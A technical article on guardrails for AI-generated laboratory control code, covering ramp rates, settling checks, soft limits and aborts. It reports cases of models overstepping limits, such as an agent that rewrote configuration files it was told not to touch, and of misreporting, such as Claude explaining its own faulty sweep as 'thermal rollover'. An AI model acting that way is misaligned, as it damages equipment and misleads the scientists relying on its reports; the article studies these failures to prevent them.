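# Safety guardrails for language models that write control code for laboratory hardware

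## How a generated script can damage an instrument

Computers control most laboratory instruments. A scientist who wants to heat a sample or move a detector writes a short program, usually in Python, that sends the commands. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write such programs from a request in plain English, and in a growing number of laboratories they also run them. *Unmodeled states and uncertain action outcomes in agentic scanning tunneling microscopy* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists chemical syntheses, accelerator measurements, tests of superconducting qubits and electron microscopy among the work these models have already done on real equipment.

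Guardrails keep mistakes in a generated script from damaging the instrument. Some are software, such as a limit on how fast a temperature may change, or a check that a motor has stopped before the next command goes out. Others are physical, such as a switch that cuts the power at the end of a motor's travel. Laboratories need them because a script can be valid Python and still damage the instrument. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a safety framework for self-driving laboratories, where software both chooses and runs the experiments, calls this the "Syntax-to-Safety Gap". This section covers ordinary mistakes, not sabotage.

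### From the request to the heater

Take a user at an X-ray instrument who types: heat the sample to 250 °C and measure for 10 seconds. The sample is at 25 °C. The model returns two lines:

```python
stage.set_temperature(250)   # degrees Celsius
detector.measure(10)         # seconds
```

The command names are invented, but real ones look much the same. *EnvTrace* (van der Vleuten, Mathur and colleagues, 2025) uses `sam.measure(1)` as the command for a one-second exposure in its tests on a simulated copy of an X-ray beamline (an experimental station) at Brookhaven National Laboratory.

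The Python script runs inside whatever framework the laboratory has set up. Many synchrotrons, the ring-shaped accelerators that produce intense X-rays, use Bluesky, a Python framework for running experiments and collecting data. Bluesky often works on top of EPICS (Experimental Physics and Industrial Control System), which represents every device as a set of named values called process variables. Software controls the stage by writing the target temperature to one process variable and reading the sensor's measurement from another.

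A driver translates the call into the instrument's own commands. Anthropic's *Model Hardware Standard research preview*, which proposes a common driver format for laboratory devices, gives "set temperature" as an example of a write command and "get temperature" as an example of a read. The driver sends the target temperature, or set-point (here 250 °C), to the controller. This electronic unit continually compares the set-point with the stage temperature measured by a sensor and adjusts the heater's power. Many controllers also store a ramp rate, the rate at which the temperature may change, in °C per minute.

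| Layer | What it has | What it normally lacks |
|---|---|---|
| User | The sample's history and tolerance, the aim of the measurement | The settings that the last user left behind |
| Language model | The request, general physics, any documentation in its prompt | The sample's tolerance, the layout of the apparatus, its present state |
| Python script | Two commands and their order | Any notion of how long heating takes |
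| Driver | The command format, sometimes a permitted range | Which sample is on the stage, and why |
| Controller | Sensor reading, set-point, ramp rate | The temperature inside the sample, the measurement about to start |
| Heater | Electrical power | Everything else |

No row contains both the sample's tolerance and the ramp rate in force. Some of the missing facts have never been in software. Anthropic notes that people keep much of what they know about a device in paper manuals or in their heads, and that code alone may not reveal, for example, the weight of a robot arm.

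A model can also control hardware without writing a script, by calling ready-made tools, usually through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets language models call external software. In *I gave Claude a laser*, a physicist describes connecting Claude to a laser diode this way. The chat program called an MCP server, which called a local web server, which passed the command through a thin layer of Python to a power supply. One tool had the description "Set current (in A) - Range [0, 5]", which gave the range of the power supply. The diode came without a data sheet and started to lase at roughly 12 milliamperes, so the tool's stated maximum was about 400 times that current. No part of the chain contained a current range for the diode itself.

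### Two faults in two lines

The script doesn't set a ramp rate, so the controller uses the rate left by the previous user. If that user was studying a delicate crystal at 2 °C per minute, the two-line script heats from 25 to 250 °C in 112.5 minutes, which is a gentle anneal. If the user was drying glassware at 100 °C per minute, the same script covers that range in 2.25 minutes and causes thermal shock.

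The other fault is in the timing. On much equipment the set-temperature call is non-blocking, which means it returns as soon as the controller accepts the number, while the heater is still warming up. The script then starts the measurement immediately. At 2 °C per minute, the sample warms only from 25.0 to 25.3 °C during a ten-second measurement. At 100 °C per minute, it warms from 25 to about 42 °C. If the data file is named after the set-point, it is labelled 250 °C in both cases. The stage also keeps heating after the script finishes, for nearly two hours at the slower rate, and any script run during that time will start with the stage at some temperature in between.

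The fix is short (an explicit ramp rate, and a wait until the sample has settled at 250 °C), but the author of the code has to think of it. In one of the laser runs, Claude changed the supply voltage in the middle of a sweep and left no settling time between readings. The resulting curve of light against current went up and down where it should have risen steadily. Claude attributed this to "thermal rollover", a real effect in which a diode's output drops as it warms. Bad data is harder to catch than a crash when it comes with a plausible physical explanation. The model was Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, and newer ones are much stronger.

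A slow ramp can also be unsafe. Cheng and colleagues ran newer models on a scanning tunnelling microscope, which images single atoms with a very sharp tip. Operators reshape a poor tip by "shaking" it, which means pressing it repeatedly into the surface in a controlled way. The agent ramped gradually to the shaking amplitude, which made each shake far longer than it had planned, and a human operator had to correct it.

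### Why fast heating breaks things

When a solid is heated, its inside warms more slowly than its surface at first. If a slab warms from both faces at a steady rate r, its centre eventually trails the faces by ΔT = rL²/2α, where L is half the thickness and α is the thermal diffusivity, a measure of how quickly heat spreads through the material. For glass 1 cm thick (α about 5 × 10⁻⁷ m²/s), the lag is 0.8 °C at 2 °C per minute and about 42 °C at 100 °C per minute. The hot outer layers expand more than the middle and stretch it. Cooling reverses the effect and puts the surface, where the scratches are, in tension. Glass and ceramics are weak in tension, and a lag of 42 °C in ordinary glass produces stresses in the tens of megapascals, comparable to the strength of a scratched piece.

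A thin film seldom cracks this way, because the lag grows with the square of the thickness. It peels instead, because the film and its substrate expand by different amounts, which strains the bond between them. That strain depends much more on how far the temperature moves than on how fast, but a slow ramp gives a polymer or glue time to relax and trapped water or solvent time to escape. On a fast ramp, the trapped liquid can turn to vapour and lift the film off.

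Samples usually decompose because the temperature overshoots. A controller that drives a heater hard may heat the stage past its set-point before it cuts the power. If the set-point is 250 °C, an overshoot of ten degrees is enough to break down a sample that decomposes at 260 °C. The stage's soldered joints, bonded sensors and ceramic heating plates can also be damaged.

Detectors are vulnerable too. In *Detector Damage at X-Ray Free-Electron Laser Sources*, Blaj, Carini and colleagues (2017) report on seven years at the Linac Coherent Light Source (LCLS), an X-ray laser in California. They warn that rapid temperature changes can damage the laser's pnCCD cameras through mechanical stress. The cameras run at about −70 to −60 °C during experiments, and the facility constantly monitors the sensor temperature.

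### Unchecked motion

A motor command is simpler than a heater command and can do damage in a second or two. The simplest error is a wrong sign. Van der Vleuten and colleagues give the example of a motor that goes to +10 when it should go to −10. The two programs differ by only one character, so a text comparison shows almost no difference, but the stage ends up 20 units from where it should be. A wrong unit is worse, because if a number meant as micrometres is read as millimetres, the stage moves a thousand times too far.

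Relative and absolute moves are easy to confuse. On the Brookhaven beamline, `sam.xr(5.8)` moves the sample by 5.8 and `sam.xabs(5.8)` moves it to 5.8. If the sample starts at zero, both commands leave it in the same place, so a trial run shows no difference. Running the relative command a second time moves the sample to 11.6. In the *EnvTrace* tests, several weaker models confused the two when scanning a grid.

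A script can cause a collision even when the position it sends the instrument to is safe. *Motion Planning for Triple-Axis Spectrometers* (2023) describes a case at Thales, a neutron instrument whose axes move at different speeds. At the end of one scan, the instrument stood close to a wall. That position and the neutral position it was to move to were both safe, but the control software normally moves all axes together. The slow monochromator axis would have lagged behind the sample axis, and the instrument would have hit the wall on the way. A check on the two end positions would have passed this move. *Advancing from Automated to Autonomous Beamline by Leveraging Computer Vision* (2025) reports that automated beamlines still depend on people watching to avoid collisions between stages, detectors and robot arms, which offers little protection when a script runs overnight.

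The hardware may also fail to do what the command specifies. In the microscope experiments, the coarse motor jammed. Before anyone told the agent about the jam, it guessed that the tip had travelled off the crystal and ordered longer moves. Later, three commands of 2,000 steps each produced a total displacement of about 6.5 nanometres. If a motor comes unstuck partway through such a command, it could travel much further than the previous attempts suggest.

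### Why ordinary testing misses these faults

Programmers normally find mistakes by running the code and looking for errors, which catches some of the mistakes models make. Kitchin (2025), in *The Evolving Role of Programming and LLMs*, asked a model for code to run a small light-measuring instrument whose Python library was newer than the model's training data. The model made up plausible commands, `set_green` and `measure_output`, for a class that did not exist. Such a script stops with an error before the instrument receives anything. The heating script raises no exception, because every command in it exists, every argument has the right type, and 250 is a plausible temperature.

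Another difficulty is that instruments carry their state, such as ramp rates, motor positions and open shutters, from one script to the next. A unit test runs a piece of code with fixed inputs and compares the output with a known answer, on the assumption that each test starts afresh. For this reason, van der Vleuten and colleagues argue that unit tests alone cannot capture how such systems behave. The physicist with the laser avoided the problem by resetting every instrument to zero before each run, which is practical with a bare diode but less so with a sample that is already cold, aligned and under vacuum. People also lose track of the state of their equipment. At LCLS, staff had placed a beam stop to shield a detector from an optical laser, then rearranged the setup during the experiment. The beam missed the stop and drilled into the sensor.

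Nobody can undo the physical result of a generated script. A developer who breaks a program can restore the previous version and try again, and models also tend to retry. Anthropic reports that when Genentech used Claude to run a protein assay, researchers had to explain that errors from foaming samples were physical failures, not software bugs. According to elmerdata's *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?*, the model had been retrying in the same well with new settings, and the extra agitation made more bubbles.

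### The record of real damage

As of December 2026, there seems to be no public account of model-written code destroying a laboratory instrument. The nearest case comes from industrial security. OECD's *AI-Assisted Exploit Development Destroys Industrial Hardware in PLC Security Test* (2026) records that researchers at Forescout, a security company, accidentally destroyed hardware while using Claude to adapt an attack from one model of industrial controller to another. The entry does not explain how the hardware was destroyed. It classifies the event as a "hazard" rather than an "incident" on the grounds that no actual harm had occurred, although its summary mentions the destroyed hardware. A database that classifies events this way will undercount broken equipment.

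Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) describes a near miss. A team was driving a robot dog with a program that Claude had largely written, and sent it forward at one metre per second for five seconds, although another team sat at a table less than five metres away. The organiser grabbed the robot and switched it off before it did any damage. A person made the arithmetic mistake, but no limit in the program caught it. OECD's *Humanoid Robot Malfunction Causes Equipment Damage and Safety Scare During Testing* (2025) records a better-known accident, in which a humanoid hanging from a crane thrashed about and brought the crane down, but the entry does not link it to code from a language model. Sisson's *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (2026) covers Berkeley's A-Lab, where robots make new materials around the clock. The faults it describes there are jammed racks, spilled samples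 and missing ingredients, which stop the run and wake a graduate student.

In one laser test, Claude left the voltage at zero and, when the light didn't change, raised the current setting to 2.2 amperes without checking the cause. This had no effect because no current flows at zero volts. If someone had then raised the voltage to the usual 5 V without lowering the current setting, the diode's current limit would have been about 180 times its lasing threshold. *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026) had GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, control a simulated robot arm. In the paper's robustness category, which is separate from malicious use and planted instructions, unsafe outcomes occurred in 71% of episodes at low reasoning effort and 76% at medium. Unsafe behaviour also occurred in runs of five selected tasks on a physical arm. The tasks were designed to provoke problems, so these figures are a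 poor guide to how often problems would occur in normal work.

The absence of accidents should probably not reassure a laboratory much, and the numbers are better evidence of this than a personal opinion.

The laser write-up mentions no broken diode in its 13 runs of the threshold task, but even if none broke, the true damage rate could be as high as one in five (at the 95% confidence level). Nobody publishes how many model-written scripts run on real instruments, so the rate can't be calculated from a larger sample.

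Laboratories also damage equipment routinely without reporting it as news. Blaj and colleagues identified 19 ways in which detectors at LCLS were damaged. The facility was replacing about one module of its main detector type every month and two pnCCD half-planes a year, even with expert staff and human-written procedures. Another failed module would not stand out among these losses, even if a language model had been involved. Software failures are easier to collect. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) catalogues cases such as an agent that was told not to modify existing code but rewrote core configuration files and left the system unable to boot.

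Exposure is growing quickly. In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) repeated the robot-dog exercise with Claude Opus 4.7 working alone. It finished four tasks in under ten minutes, compared with 181 minutes for the earlier Claude-assisted team and 361 for the unassisted team. Past accidents are a poor guide to the risk because the record is short and exposure is changing so fast. A laboratory can learn more by asking what the worst valid command would do to the part that receives it. Damage matters less for the laser diodes, which cost seven dollars for ten, than for the pnCCD cameras, which are expensive and hard to replace or repair.

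## Rate limits, default values and settling checks in instrument software

The two-line heating script needs a limit on how fast the temperature changes and a wait before the measurement. Existing instrument software packages have long included both, so a laboratory can borrow most of its protections from them. These packages also have gaps, which a model that has learned from their documentation may reproduce.

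### Changing a value in small steps

A program can limit a rate by never sending the final set-point in one go. It reads the present value, moves at most one step towards the target, waits and repeats:

next set-point = present value ± step

Dey, Shaw and colleagues (2026), in *PySiPMGUI*, use this rule when testing silicon photomultipliers, which are light sensors that can detect single photons. Sudden voltage changes can damage these sensors. Their Python program controls a source-measure unit, a power supply that also measures the voltage and current it delivers. If the next step would go past the target, the program sends the target value instead.

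Suppose the target is 28.2 V and the user chooses steps of 0.5 V with a wait of one second. After 56 full steps the output is at 28.0 V, and a last step of 0.2 V finishes the ramp in just under a minute. The average rate is the step size divided by the wait, here 0.5 V per second. Steps of 5 V every ten seconds would give the same average rate but expose the sensor to jumps ten times as large, so a stepped ramp needs a limit on step size as well as on rate.

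The program takes the "present value" from the instrument's measured output, which limits the voltage jump when a fault clears. If a faulty sensor starts to draw too much current at 20 V, the power supply's current limit holds the output at 20 V, whatever the set-point. Because the program steps from the measured output, it never sets more than 20.5 V. A program that stepped from its own last command could continue to 28.2 V while the output stayed at 20 V. If the fault then cleared, the sensor would receive the other 8.2 V at once. Claude's 2.2-ampere setting in the laser tests carried a similar risk.

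Dey and colleagues' program also compares the requested and measured voltages in every cycle. If they differ by a full step or more, the program treats this as a sign that the current limit has taken effect and ramps the voltage back to zero. Near zero it halves the step, because some supplies can deliver both polarities and a coarse step might reverse the voltage on the sensor.

Another check stops the run when the measured current comes within 20 nanoamperes of a limit chosen by the user. The published condition, |limit − measured| ≤ 20 nA, can miss a sudden rise. If the current jumps from 100 nA below the limit to 100 nA above it between two readings, the difference is 100 nA both times and the run continues. Testing whether the current is *greater than* the limit minus 20 nA would fix this. Dey and colleagues call these checks interlocks, but both run inside the Python program and stop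 when it stops, so only the current limit in the power supply would still work after a crash.

### Ramps in the script and ramps in the controller

The stepped ramp has the same weakness. If a script raises a heater's set-point by 2 °C every minute and crashes after an hour, the stage stays at 145 °C until somebody notices. If the script instead sends the rate and the final set-point to a controller with its own ramp function, the stage keeps heating at 2 °C per minute after the crash, reaches 250 °C about 50 minutes later and stays there.

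The controller's ramp is usually the better choice for a sample that might crack, because the controller still limits the heating rate after the script crashes. It is worse for a sample that can withstand 250 °C for ten minutes but not for a weekend. In both cases the heater stays on after the crash, so something other than the script has to turn it off.

A ramp run by the hardware can also be easy to interrupt. NI's *IviACPwrVoltageRamp Behavior Model* describes a standard driver interface for AC power sources, in which the ramp command may return while the voltage is still changing. During that time, a script should only check whether the ramp is still running or abort it. Any other call, even one that reads a property, might end the ramp. A model could therefore break the procedure by adding a line that logs another property during the ramp, even though such logging is normally good laboratory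 practice.

"Jogging" a motor is more dangerous than either kind of ramp, because one message starts the motor and another stops it. *Motor Record and related software*, the manual for the standard EPICS motor software, warns that if a busy network loses the second message, the motor keeps running until it reaches its limit switch or hard stop. A script that crashes between the two messages would have the same effect. An ordinary move to a position is safer, because the motor controller already has the target position.

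### When the script leaves out the rate

None of this helps if nobody specifies a rate. A driver can deal with a missing rate in three ways, which in Python differ by a few characters:

```python
def set_temperature(target, rate=None):  # inherit the stored rate
def set_temperature(target, rate=2.0):   # capped default, refuse above 10
def set_temperature(target, *, rate):    # mandatory parameter
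```

A driver that keeps the instrument's existing rate makes the result depend on the previous user, but it also preserves a rate that a scientist has just set by hand on the front panel. The driver can't distinguish that rate from one left over from last week.

A capped default makes the script behave the same way every time. The number is hard to choose because a default that is safe for one sample can ruin another. Two degrees per minute protects a glass plate, but a metallic glass (a metal frozen in a disordered state) may crystallise during such a slow ramp, while a faster one would bring it to the same temperature intact. Electrical defaults have the same problem. *Keithley 2400 SourceMeter*, the manual page for one driver in the popular Python instrument library PyMeasure, describes an older function for applying a voltage that allows up to 0.1 amperes unless the caller chooses another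 limit. That current is harmless for many resistors, but it is about eight times the current at which the diode in the laser tests began to lase. The developers have since deprecated the function and recommend setting the limit separately.

Some default settings look like rate limits but don't cap the rate. The same driver has a function, `ramp_to_voltage`, which by default takes 30 steps with a pause of 0.02 seconds between them, whatever the size of the change. A change of 1 V therefore goes in steps of 33 millivolts, and a change of 200 V goes in steps of 6.7 V in the same 0.6 seconds. In the documentation of another Python driver, keithley2600, the equivalent call specifies 1 V steps 0.1 seconds apart, so a larger change takes longer. QuMADA, a package for ramping and measuring quantum devices, lets the caller set both a ramp rate and a maximum ramp time. If the requested rate is too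 slow to finish in time, QuMADA increases it. For example, someone who asks for a 1 V change at 0.1 V per second, with a maximum of five seconds, gets 0.2 V per second.

Designers also have to decide what happens when a caller exceeds the cap. PyMeasure's *Validator functions* describes two options, `strict_range`, which raises an error, and `truncated_range`, which silently replaces the value with the nearest permitted one. With a cap of 10 °C per minute, a request for 100 either fails or becomes 10. Silent clipping protects the hardware equally well, but the script and its log still contain the number 100. The developers advise using the strict version by default. That advice is even better for generated code, because a model can use an error message to correct the script but gets no sign that a value was clipped. The EPICS motor software silently clips excessive speeds to the permitted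 range.

Making a parameter mandatory removes the need to choose a default. If a script calls `set_temperature(250)` and leaves out a mandatory parameter, Python raises an error before anything reaches the heater. Lab::Measurement's *Lab::Moose::Instrument::Keithley2400* (2023), a Perl driver, lists four "mandatory protection settings": the largest step, the largest rate, the minimum and the maximum. With the values in its example, a change from 0 to 9 V takes 9,000 one-millivolt steps over 15 minutes.

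Requiring a `rate` argument doesn't stop a language model from making up a number. When a call fails because `rate` is missing, the quickest way to clear the error is to write `rate=5` or copy the value from the example in the manual. The driver can't distinguish an invented 5 from one the scientist gave, so the call runs, whereas the method names that the model invented in Kitchin's experiment failed at once.

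The Perl driver takes its settings once, when the program connects to the instrument, so a person can fill them in and let the model write only the later call that changes the voltage. A laboratory could also make the sample name mandatory and have the driver look up the permitted rate in a file kept by whoever mounted the sample. An invented name would fail the lookup. For an irreplaceable sample, a mandatory rate with a cap set by a person is probably the best of these arrangements. A capped default is enough where a slow rate is always safe, as with an empty stage.

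### Deciding when a temperature has settled

A ramp rate does nothing about the early measurement. For that the script needs a settling check, which has three numbers:

- The tolerance is how far the reading may be from the set-point, for example 0.5 °C.
- The dwell time is how long the reading must stay within the tolerance without leaving it.
- The timeout is how long the script waits before it gives up and reports an error.

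PyMeasure's *Oxford Instruments Intelligent Temperature Controller 503* documents a wait function with a default tolerance of 0.01 kelvin, a stability interval of 10 seconds and a timeout of one hour. The function also allows 300 seconds for the apparatus to reach thermal equilibrium. These defaults suit a controller that changes temperature in well under an hour. The heating script's ramp takes 112.5 minutes, so the function would time out before the ramp finished.

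Some programs check how fast the temperature is changing instead of its value. *Interfacing of High Temperature Z-meter Setup Using Python* (Patel, Sisodia and Pandey, 2017) describes an automated rig that measures thermoelectric materials, which turn heat into electricity. The program powers a heater and reads the sample's hot-side temperature every five seconds. When the temperature has risen by less than 0.006 kelvin between readings five times in a row, the program treats the rig as steady and starts to measure.

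Six thousandths of a degree sounds strict. How strict it really is depends on how slowly the apparatus responds. Many heated objects approach their final temperature in a first-order way, which means that the rate of change is proportional to the distance still to go:

rate = (final temperature − present temperature) / τ

Here τ is the time constant, the time in which the remaining distance shrinks to about 37% of its value. Multiplying both sides by τ gives the remaining error:

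remaining error = τ × rate

The rig's threshold of 0.006 K in 5 seconds is a rate of 0.0012 K per second. If the time constant τ is 600 seconds, the temperature first meets the criterion while it is still 600 × 0.0012 = 0.72 K from its final value. Requiring five readings in a row reduces the chance that noise triggers a pass, but it adds only 20 seconds, in which the error falls to about 0.69 K. The apparatus would need another 19 minutes to come within 0.1 K. The same threshold would leave an error of only 0.07 K with a time constant of one minute, and 4.3 K with a time constant of an hour.

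Checking only the rate of temperature change does less harm on the thermoelectric rig than it would elsewhere, because the program there sets a heater power, not a target temperature, and records the actual temperature at both ends of the sample. In a script meant to heat a stage to 250 °C, the stage might level off at 231 °C because the heater was too weak. The rate would then fall to zero and the script would measure at the wrong temperature. The printed code also checks only whether the temperature is *rising* too fast, so a stage that was cooling by a degree every reading, perhaps because its heater had failed, would pass after five readings. Taking the absolute value of the change would fix that. The printed loop also has no timeout, so it would keep running if the stage never settled.

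A rate test checks that the stage's temperature has stopped changing, but the software also needs a tolerance test to check that it has stopped at the right temperature. A tolerance test alone can pass while the temperature is still changing. A stage that overshoots at 10 °C per minute, for example, spends 12 seconds within 1 °C of the set-point on its way past. The Paul Scherrer Institute (PSI) in Switzerland has a wait command for its muon instruments with an optional stability time. If a user sets this to zero, the script proceeds as soon as the temperature is within tolerance.

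A dwell time detects the overshoot if it is longer than the time the stage's temperature takes to cross the tolerance band. At 2 °C per minute, the temperature crosses a band of ±1 °C in 60 seconds, so a 60-second dwell time is just too short. Slower ramps need longer dwell times or narrower bands.

Some controllers also complicate settling checks by ramping their own set-point. During a ramp from 25 to 250 °C, the controller may report a set-point of 31 °C, then 32 °C. apstools, a set of additions to Bluesky from Argonne National Laboratory, keeps a separate `target` value for such controllers, but its completion test compares the reading with the current set-point and has no dwell time. A stage that follows the ramp closely could therefore count as finished near the start. The settling check should use the final temperature that the script requested.

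Even a correct settling check covers only the temperature at the sensor. *Control Stability*, by the temperature controller maker Lake Shore, explains a built-in check on the stage and recommends allowing more time for the sample. In the 1 cm glass plate, the temperature difference between the faces and the centre decays with a time constant of about 20 seconds. A sample in a vacuum that barely touches the stage may take far longer to settle.

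### Reporting readiness and enforcing it

A settling check protects a measurement only if something acts on the result. *The SuperCam Infrared Spectrometer for the Perseverance Rover of the Mars2020 mission* (Fouchet, Reess and colleagues, 2021) describes an instrument that enforces some conditions and only reports others. A logic chip controls the small electric cooler that keeps the detector cold. The chip limits cooling to 0.5 °C per second and, until the detector reaches −25 °C, limits warming to 1 °C per second. If a new set-point arrives during a ramp, the ramp restarts from the detector's actual temperature. These limits apply even when a command changes only the set-point.

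The instrument also has a flag called *TECready*, which becomes 1 when the detector is no more than 1 °C above its set-point. The instrument returns the flag with the data, so scientists can consider it when they analyse the spectrum, but the flag does not prevent a measurement. Allowing the measurement either way makes sense when the worst outcome is a poor spectrum.

Despite its name, the flag can also be 1 when the detector is far too cold. The paper's table of returned values describes it as "within 1K of the setpoint", but the stated rule has no lower bound. If an operator raised the set-point from −90 to −70 °C, the flag would be 1 throughout the warming, even at the start, when the detector was 20 °C too cold.

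The same spectrometer's software calculates how long a measurement will take before starting it. If the time is more than 150 seconds, the software reduces the number of repeated readings, and if that isn't enough, it aborts the command. Fouchet and colleagues explain that an unpredictable duration would have complicated the schedule of the rover's other instruments.

A ready flag only helps if the model writes code that checks it. The two-line heating script would have run the same way even on a stage with an accurate flag. If starting early could damage the sample or detector, the measurement command itself should check the flag and fail when the stage isn't ready. This check takes one line in the driver and works regardless of who writes the script.

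### Limits, steps and waits in common packages

Widely used packages divide this work in different ways. QCoDeS is a Python framework for electronic measurements, especially on quantum devices. The library ophyd represents hardware as Python objects for Bluesky. The EPICS motor record is the set of process variables through which EPICS runs one motor.

| Package | Limits | Steps and rates | Waiting |
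|---|---|---|---|
| QCoDeS | Validators raise an error outside a range | Maximum step and delay, both off by default | The call returns after the last step; an optional delay sets a minimum time per step |
| PyMeasure | Strict or clipping, as the driver's author chooses | Ramp functions in some drivers | Wait functions in some drivers |
| ophyd's *Positioners* | Optional low and high limits | Left to the device | A status object, with optional timeout and settling time |
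| EPICS motor record | Soft limits on position, maximum speed | Speed and acceleration time for each motor | A "done moving" value, with optional delay |

In ophyd, setting a device is a non-blocking command. According to an ophyd tutorial, the call writes the set-point and immediately returns a status object, which is marked "finished" when the hardware reports completion. A script that ignores this object has the same timing fault as the two-line script. ophyd's *Status objects (Futures)* gives the default extra settling time as zero and the default timeout as none, so a script may wait forever. The developers strongly recommend setting a finite timeout. Their example of a temperature controller is meant to show how to connect the signals and sets no limits, timeout or settling time, so a model that copies it will leave them out too.

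QCoDeS has the most complete stepping rule of the four. When a user sets a maximum step, the software divides a large change into steps and checks each intermediate value against the limits before sending it. It starts from the last value it stored, whereas PySiPMGUI takes a fresh reading. Suppose the stored value is 0 V but someone has turned the knob to 5 V by hand. A ramp to 1 V in steps of 0.1 V then begins with a command for 0.1 V, a drop of 4.9 V. Users can set a maximum age for stored values, after which the software takes a new reading, but there is no maximum by default. If the software can't find a numerical starting value, it logs a warning and jumps to the target.

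The laser tool had only the instrument's own range, and a tighter limit would have helped. Most QCoDeS drivers also accept any value the instrument can produce, but the QCoDeS tutorial shows how to add a tighter range to suit the device connected to the instrument. In its example, an output that allows −800 to 400 gets an additional range of −500 to 300, so a request for 350 fails.

The tutorial then removes the extra range with a single command and successfully sets 350. A generated script running in the same Python session could do the same, perhaps while trying to clear an error. The soft limits of the EPICS motor record are also writable, although a facility can restrict who may write to them. Such limits catch mistakes in a script that doesn't change them, but they have to be stored where the script can't write if they are to stop one that would.

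In some instrument software, setting a limit to zero disables the protection, though a person or a model might reasonably write zero to mean "do not move". A maximum speed of zero in the EPICS motor record disables the speed check, and a maximum step of zero in QCoDeS disables stepping. Positioner code from PSI skips its range check if the lower and upper limits are equal, so limits of (0, 0) disable that check.

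When a motor move ends, the motor record compares the final position with the requested one and tries again if the difference is too large. If the last permitted attempt also misses, the record still marks the move as finished but sets a separate value, MISS, to 1. A script that waits for "done moving" and doesn't read MISS will then measure in the wrong place. MISS would also reveal a jammed motor, like the one on the scanning tunnelling microscope, as long as the position comes from an independent sensor and not from counting the steps sent. According to the manual, the soft limits should change when someone changes the motor's step size, but they don't.

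### The repaired script

The heating script can now have its missing parts. The settling check goes into a function:

```python
import time

def wait_until_settled(stage, target, tolerance, dwell, timeout):
    start = time.monotonic()
    entered = None                  # when the reading came into range
    while time.monotonic() - start < timeout:
        error = abs(stage.read_temperature() - target)
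        if not error <= tolerance:
            entered = None          # outside: start the dwell again
        elif entered is None:
            entered = time.monotonic()
        elif time.monotonic() - entered >= dwell:
            return
        time.sleep(1)
    raise TimeoutError("stage did not settle")
```

The code uses `not error <= tolerance` instead of `error > tolerance` because some drivers return "not a number" (NaN) when a sensor comes loose. In Python, both `<=` and `>` comparisons with NaN are false, so with `error > tolerance` the function would treat the stage as being at the right temperature even though the sensor was disconnected.

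The two original lines become:

```python
target = 250                        # °C
rate = 2.0                          # °C per minute, from the scientist

begin = stage.read_temperature()
stage.set_ramp_rate(rate)
if not abs(stage.read_ramp_rate() - rate) < 0.01:
    raise RuntimeError("controller did not accept the ramp rate")
stage.set_temperature(target)

ramp_time = abs(target - begin) / rate * 60        # seconds
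wait_until_settled(stage, target, tolerance=0.5, dwell=120,
                   timeout=ramp_time + 1800)
detector.measure(10)
```

The script sends the ramp rate before the set-point because otherwise the controller would start heating at the old rate. It then reads the rate back in case the controller clipped it. From 25 °C the ramp takes 6,750 seconds, and the timeout allows another half hour. A stage moving at 2 °C per minute crosses the ±0.5 °C band in 30 seconds, so the script requires 120 seconds in the band to rule out a stage that is only passing through.

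Most of this code belongs in the driver, where someone can test it once on the real stage. If a model writes a new settling loop for every experiment, it could omit the absolute value or the timeout in any of them. If a single `heat_to(target, *, rate)` command handled both the ramp and the wait, the model would again have to write only two lines.

Even with better code, the rate has to come from the user. The user never mentioned one, so a model that writes `rate = 2.0` without asking has guessed. The comment "from the scientist" would then be false, but the script would still run.

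When the function times out, it raises an error and Python stops the script before the measurement, which protects the data. But the controller still has a set-point of 250 °C and keeps the heater on.

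## Aborts and emergency stops

Laboratory manuals use "stop" for at least four different things. The weakest is an error that ends a script, like the timeout in the repaired heating script.

| Kind of stop | What it does | What must still work |
|---|---|---|
| Exception in the script | Skips the remaining lines | The Python process |
| Abort by the experiment framework | Ends the run and sends clean-up commands | The Python process, the network, each device's controller |
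| Stop command to one device | Halts a motor or changes a set-point | A program to send it, the network, the controller |
| Emergency stop circuit | Removes power, sometimes after a controlled stop | The circuit, plus the motor drive if the stop is a controlled one |

A button's label does not reliably show whether it is an abort or an emergency stop. *E-Stopped*, a page from the manual of a laboratory automation program, describes an "E-Stop" button that pauses a Python process and sends stop commands to pumps and robot arms. That button needs a working computer, so it is an abort. *Shutdown sequence* documents another control program, in which "Stop" and "Emergency Stop" start the same shutdown, and pressing "Emergency Stop" after "Stop" changes nothing.

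### Clean-up code

A script can at least leave the apparatus in a known state when it fails. In Python, the usual way is a `finally` block:

```python
try:
    stage.heat_to(250, rate=2.0)
    detector.measure(10)
finally:
    stage.set_temperature(25)
```

The last line runs whether the measurement succeeds, the heating times out or somebody presses Ctrl+C, but not if the operating system kills the process or the computer loses power. The controller lowers the temperature at its stored rate, so the script can exit at once. If the script did this itself in steps, it would have to keep running for nearly two more hours.

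Clean-up code can also do damage. Suppose the sample is already at 200 °C from an earlier run and the controller rejects the new ramp rate. The script correctly raises an error, but its `finally` block then cools the sample to 25 °C at 100 °C per minute, the rate set by the previous user.

*Aborting safely*, from the same manual as *Shutdown sequence*, warns that if someone interrupts a procedure, the program does not jump to a safe-shutdown step at the end. So cooling commands that must run on an abort belong in a `finally` block.

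Bluesky runs experiments as "plans", which hand over their commands one at a time. If Python closes a plan early, a `finally` block that tries to send another command causes an error, so clean-up needs a different method. BCDA-APS's *How to interrupt/stop/abort a running plan & recover to safe settings*, a guide from the Advanced Photon Source in Illinois, recommends Bluesky's `finalize_decorator`, which runs a clean-up plan after the main one. In its example, a plan opens a shutter, takes a reading and closes the shutter. An error during the reading would leave the shutter open, but with the decorator, the clean-up plan closes it.

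Clean-up code can easily go wrong, as two of the guide's own examples show. In its last demonstration, a plan aborts itself, and the printed output shows the clean-up plan starting but the shutter still open at the end. The guide's schematic function for restoring earlier settings uses an undefined variable, so a script that copied it would crash while restoring them. Because clean-up code seldom runs, faults like these can go unnoticed for years. Before relying on it, a laboratory should deliberately trigger each kind of exit with an empty stage.

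### Interrupting a Bluesky run

The documentation from NSLS-II, the Brookhaven synchrotron, explains how to interrupt Bluesky's RunEngine, the component that carries out a plan. Pressing Ctrl+C once lets the current step finish and pauses the run at the next checkpoint, a place where it can safely resume. Pressing it twice pauses the run immediately. The user then chooses what happens next:

| Command | Plan's clean-up code | Moving devices | Result |
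|---|---|---|---|
| Pause (Ctrl+C) | Waits | Stopped | The run can resume from the last checkpoint |
| `RE.stop()` | Runs | Stopped | Bluesky marks the run "success" |
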